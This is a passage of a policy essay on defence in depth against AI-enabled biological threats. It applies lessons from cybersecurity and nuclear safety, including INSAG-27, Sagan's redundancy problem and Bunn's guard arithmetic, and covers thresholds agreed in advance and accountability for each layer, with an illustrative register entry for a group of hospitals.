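*Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* proposes applying cybersecurity practices to biosecurity. The paper compares today's biosecurity to a castle and moat because it relies on fixed lists of known threats, which AI-designed organisms might not match. It recommends assuming that some threats will get past the lists and checking for them continuously. Laboratories and suppliers would track biological designs securely, testers would probe the defences before attackers did,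 and organisations would share warnings, much as security companies do.

Parts of this would transfer well to DNA screening. A DNA supplier could check every order from a long-standing customer as carefully as the first, since somebody may have stolen the customer's account. Simulated orders, which the new American screening policy already includes, give suppliers some of the regular practice that cyber defenders get from real attacks. Shared warnings would also help, provided they didn't reveal to attackers which checks were weak.

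Tracking designs is less likely to work. Like the hidden marks in AI-generated proteins, it depends on the toolmaker's cooperation, and someone who runs an open tool on a private computer could leave the tracking out. Suppliers would then have to do the checks when the person ordered DNA or equipment, as they do now.

The larger difficulty in applying "assume breach" to biology is containment. Network owners who assume that an intruder is already inside can divide the network, disconnect the infected part and rebuild it. People can't live permanently in separate segments, and quarantine is far more disruptive than unplugging a computer. In addition to continuous checking, assuming breach in biology would therefore require paying for defences that limit spread before anyone has identified the pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and respirators that people already have at home.

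## Who answers for each layer and how it is tested

Every layer of defence needs somebody to look after it. An air filter in a school stops protecting pupils if nobody replaces it, and stored respirators eventually go out of date. In a nuclear plant, the company that holds the licence must keep every safeguard working, and a regulator can close the plant if the company doesn't.

No single organisation runs all the defences against AI misuse. According to Axios, RAND's August 2026 plan against AI-enabled biological weapons depends on government, scientists, the public health sector and technology companies. Cyber defence also depends on software firms and everyone who runs a network. If an AI developer's filter was off, a DNA supplier failed to spot a dangerous order and a hospital ran out of respirators, each could blame the others.

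No single budget covers all the layers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million pounds spent on an AI developer's filters would cut the expected harm by 1 per cent, while the same sum spent on hospital backups would cut it by 4 per cent. A plant operator choosing between two such safeguards for its own plant would buy the more effective one, but an AI developer has little reason to pay for a hospital's backups.

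A plant operator can also test an alarm and a valve in one exercise and discover that they use the same sensor. When layers have separate owners, each owner usually tests alone, if at all, so a weakness that two layers share can go unnoticed. Some owners still have the authority to stop, since AI developers can suspend closed models and DNA suppliers can hold orders. But nobody can suspend open-weight models, and closing a hospital because its defences are poor would hurt the people those defences protect.

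### Institutional strength in depth

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, and international reviewers had visited in 2007. None of them corrected the weaknesses in the plant's design and emergency planning. The IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), known as INSAG-27, concluded that institutions need layers as much as equipment does, which it calls "institutional strength in depth".

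The nuclear industry is the first part of the system and has four layers of its own. The operator checks its own work, the country's other nuclear companies hold it to account, the World Association of Nuclear Operators sends reviewers from abroad, and bodies outside the industry, such as the IAEA, also review it. The regulator is the second part and needs similar layers. The third part consists of outside stakeholders, including workers, neighbours, the press, campaign groups and parliament. The regulator can stop the industry if it neglects safety, and the public and its representatives can press for reform if the regulator neglects safety too.

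Each part should be independent of the others but open with them. The safety group thought that having to explain a reactor design at a public meeting keeps operators and regulators attentive, even though most of the public can't judge the design. Inside the company, the group wanted safety inspectors who don't answer to the managers running the plant, a board that puts safety before profit, and enough technical staff to judge what contractors are selling.

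INSAG-27 still gives the operator the main responsibility. Without the operator's leadership, responsibility spreads so widely that "no single entity feels responsible". The operator also has the most to lose if a supplier's work is unsafe. This incentive is much weaker for defences against AI misuse. A DNA supplier pays for screening, but most of the people it protects aren't its customers, and an attack might cost the supplier very little. Making the supplier responsible for screening therefore won't be enough unless a law, a condition of public funding or the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to screen well.

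A counterpart to INSAG-27 could be built one layer at a time. Much of it is already planned for DNA screening in the United States, where suppliers will run the checks and NIST will test the suppliers. The suppliers could also review one another, as nuclear operators do, and a committee of Congress could question NIST about the results. A hospital's backups would need a different set of institutions. Somebody would then have to review all the layers together, and INSAG-27 gives responsibility for the whole system to the government. The natural candidate is a small national office that runs none of the defences itself, knows who runs each one, and reports to the legislature.

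Such an office could become a common cause of failure, as the shared assumption that Japan's nuclear plants were safe did before Fukushima. If its staff all believed that AI added little to the biological threat, they might neglect several layers at once. The group suggests inviting challenge from people who don't share the assumption. Here, that would include both people who think the danger is exaggerated and people who think it is underrated.

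The nuclear industry's openness is harder to copy. The group told nuclear experts to keep publishing safety information even though some readers may misuse it, and allowed security exceptions only where clearly needed. Such exceptions will be needed more often in defending against deliberate misuse, because attackers can read the reports. The legislature could examine detailed test results in private, but the public would then have to trust its judgement.

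The scheme also has nobody to fill the operator's role once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can answer for its tests before release, but a person running a private copy has no board or safety inspectors. The government has to treat this as a known gap and make sure that the other layers don't depend on having an operator.

### How extra guards can make a site less secure

Adding more layers and overseers may not make a defence stronger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less secure.

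The first is the common-mode error, also called common-cause failure. A second pair of engines makes an aircraft less likely to lose all power, but either of the added engines could explode and bring it down. Each extra guard might likewise be working for the attackers. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) retells a case from one of Sagan's books. The United States kept a B-52 bomber flying over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so the crew could check whether a loss of contact meant an attack. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have concluded that an attack had begun.

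Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people do less because they expect others to act. He drew on figures, reported in Institutional Investor, that a lone witness to a crime calls the police 75 per cent of the time and that each extra witness makes any one of them about 15 per cent less likely to call. Professionals may shirk too. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design writer Don Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem.

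The third reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risk because one feels safer. Drivers with seat belts may drive faster, and a government that believes its nuclear sites are well guarded may build more of them.

Adding defences against AI misuse could backfire in three ways. If AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warnings about suspicious customers, more people will be able to leak them. A second reviewer of a DNA order may check it less carefully, assuming that the first was thorough. And an AI developer might publish a riskier model because DNA screening has improved. Suppose, with invented figures, that better screening halves the harm expected from a given model, but developers respond by releasing models that are three times as dangerous. The total expected harm would then rise by half.

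Sagan's argument builds on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow was most concerned about systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in unexpected ways, with tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly affects the rest. He thought that accidents in such systems were inevitable and that nobody should build one if an accident would be catastrophic.

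### Can anyone manage these effects?

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow's conclusion was too pessimistic. They accept much of what he wrote about duplicate safeguards, but reply that engineers have other options, many of which simplify a system. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. A ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink.

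A hospital could follow this advice by disconnecting an old scanner from the internet instead of buying another program to monitor it. Paper records also help, whatever has happened to the computers. Divided ownership has an advantage too, because a failure at a sewage-testing laboratory doesn't shut down a hospital, whereas a failure in one part of a reactor can disable another. Central coordination would weaken this advantage if it made every organisation depend on the same software or office.

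The dispute over guards is partly about arithmetic. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, points out that the result depends on how fast each guard's performance falls as the force grows. If *n* guards each have a chance *e* of stopping an attack, and one success is enough, the chance that the force succeeds is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

In Sagan's example, a lone guard succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and each extra guard lowers everyone's success rate by 15 percentage points. In Bunn's version, each extra guard instead reduces the others' success rate to 85 or 95 per cent of its previous level. The table gives the chance that the whole force succeeds.

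| Guards | 15 points lost per extra guard | Multiplied by 0.85 | Multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, six guards are worthless, which is hard to believe when many sites employ far more. Under the mildest rule, each extra guard helps, but less than the one before. No public data showed which rule was most accurate, and Bunn thought this probably varied from site to site.

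A larger guard force can also reduce the risk from traitors. It has enough people to require two guards for any critical task, so that no single traitor can carry it out, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. But Bunn also added to Sagan's worries by pointing out that plants that expand quickly may overwork their guards or rush the background checks. There was some evidence of both at American plants after 2001.

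In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's effects. When managers hired more guards without improving supervision, security rose at first, then fell as infiltrators got in. Shirking by itself wasted guards without reducing security, but it made infiltration worse because managers hired more people to compensate. Overcompensation gradually left the sites more exposed. The decline disappeared when supervision grew with the force. Ghaffarzadegan chose the numbers in the model, so the simulation illustrates how the effects might combine but doesn't measure them.

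These replies suggest that an organisation adding a layer should expand supervision at the same time, or the new layer may cause more problems than it prevents. The organisation can reduce shirking by giving each reviewer a different question, such as who the customer is or what the DNA sequence does, and by slipping in test cases that show how each reviewer performs. To limit overcompensation, an AI developer that wants to rely on a new societal layer should first show that the layer works and estimate how much of its benefit a riskier release would use up.

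Safety planners often forget Norman's point that if a precaution gets in the way, the most dedicated workers will find a way round it, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. If a hospital login takes two minutes in an emergency, nurses will soon be sharing passwords.

### How a layer keeps its credit

A safeguard that once met the chemical industry's seven conditions for credit may stop meeting them after a few years of staff turnover and software updates, so its owner has to keep showing that it works. The owner should be a named person with a deputy and a budget, rather than a department, so that someone specific can be reached at any hour.

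Periodic tests are the main evidence that a layer works. Bunn recommends that teams independent of the guards design the tests, since guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be shirking. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks with weapons like those used in laser tag. The guards know when each test is coming, which makes it easier to repel than a real attack, but the tests have still uncovered weaknesses that the sites then fixed. DNA suppliers and network owners can run more realistic tests by simulating orders or intrusions without warning.

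The owner also needs a record of failures, including near misses that staff report in confidence. A change should prompt a review even if the next test isn't due for months. This includes changes outside the organisation, such as a more capable AI model, a new supplier or the closure of a neighbouring hospital.

Rehearsal tests the people who have to act and whether they agree about who does what. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus had escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. In this series of exercises, RAND asks participants to play the US president's most senior security advisers, who must diagnose the crisis and recommend a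 response.

The participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally, and whether they would restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The recommendations also depended on how they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress, and what they thought would deter an enemy or escalate the conflict. They ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build.

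That ranking is informed opinion and doesn't show how well surveillance would work. The exercises were also about national decisions. Twelve or so people around a table can discover that they disagree about when to restrict a model, but to find out whether a sewage laboratory runs out of supplies, the laboratory has to process samples at the speed an outbreak would require.

A workshop that RAND held with the organisation Helena in Washington on 14 and 15 January 2026 dealt more directly with who is responsible for each measure. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 participants from AI, biotechnology, biosecurity and other fields worked in small teams on different parts of the path from an AI model to harm. They identified the dependencies, possible failures and trade-offs of each measure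 they proposed, and drew up preliminary plans for who should do what.

This is the right information to collect, and it makes hidden dependencies easier to find. If two proposed measures depend on the same laboratory, for example, somebody can ask what happens when that laboratory is full. But a workshop can't make anyone accept a task, so its list of responsibilities becomes useful only when each organisation on it agrees, appoints somebody and sets aside the money.

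### Thresholds agreed in advance

A reactor's operating limits specify what the operator must do when something goes wrong, so nobody has to argue during a breakdown about whether it is serious enough to justify a shutdown. If one of two emergency generators fails, for instance, the rules typically allow some days for repairs and then require a shutdown.

Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, describes a similar rule in public health. In 2023 the H5N1 bird flu virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of a real emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unusual rise, and decided to wait. A rise might have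 forced the government to commit billions of dollars within days. The agreed threshold helped prevent both a missed emergency and a false alarm.

In October 2026 Panjabi proposed three signs to watch for with AI, each with an action:

- A person without advanced biological training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. This calls for independent testing of models before release.
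- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. This calls for more screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of synthesis machines.

The proposal is a good start, but it isn't yet an operating limit. Some of its actions have to come before the warning signs because they are needed to detect them. Without a way to trace designs, a supplier may not know that a sequence came from AI, and without independent tests, novices may become more capable without anyone noticing. The proposal also needs a number for "substantially", and a deadline and a responsible person for each action.

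An invented example shows what a complete threshold might look like. Independent testers regularly ask novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task, with and without AI. If the success rate with AI ever exceeds the rate without it by more than 15 percentage points, the health minister has 30 days to order a specified number of respirators or explain to parliament why not. Setting the 15-point figure in advance would let people dispute it before a crisis.

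Lee and five colleagues at RAND found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in AI-enabled biotechnology. Their "if-then" plan, published in December 2026, includes steps for officials to take before dangerous abilities arrive. The voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI companies signed in October includes internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards, but Panjabi notes that it largely leaves the companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. A nuclear operator needs a regulator's approval for its limits. An AI company under pressure to launch a product has an obvious reason to set that threshold too high.

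Once a model's weights are public, no one can shut it down, so crossing a threshold has to trigger action in the other layers. Tests of the best closed models can provide the warning, with thresholds set earlier for the defences that take longest to build.

### A register entry on paper

The national office could keep a register with one entry for each societal layer. The following entry is for an invented group of six hospitals, with invented figures.

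| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Layer | Offline copies of patient records |
| Owner | The group's head of IT, by name, and a named deputy |
| Function | Restore the records within 24 hours of an attack, whichever AI model the attacker used |
| Evidence | 12 drills in three years, of which 11 met the target |
| Shared dependencies | The login service that the main system also uses; two technicians who would also have to repair the network |
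| Last test | October 2026: restoration took 31 hours, because the testers had switched off the login service |
| Fallback | Paper records, which can support emergency care and 40 per cent of appointments for five days |
| Next review | January 2027, or sooner if the software, supplier or staff change |

The one failure in 12 drills matters more than the 11 successes. It was the first drill without the login service, which a real attack might well disable. The earlier drills showed that staff could copy the records back when everything else was working. Until the hospitals have another way to log in, the office should not count this layer as protection against an attack that disables the login service.

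Suppose that the head of IT sets up emergency accounts that don't use the service. The count of drills should then start again, because the layer has changed. If *n* drills in a row succeed, the hospitals can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 22 per cent after 12 drills. They would need 29 successes in a row to support a figure of one in ten, or more than seven years of quarterly drills. If 29 hospital groups with similar systems each ran one drill and reported the result honestly, they could have the same evidence within a few months. That is a practical reason for separate owners to share their records, although the combined figure would tell them little about a group whose arrangements were unusual.

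As with DNA suppliers' test results, the office should publish only a general summary of the entry. It should also record who relies on the layer. For example, a neighbouring hospital may plan to send its patients to this group if it is attacked. The head of IT would then have to warn that hospital that October's drill showed the group may have to work on paper for longer than a day.
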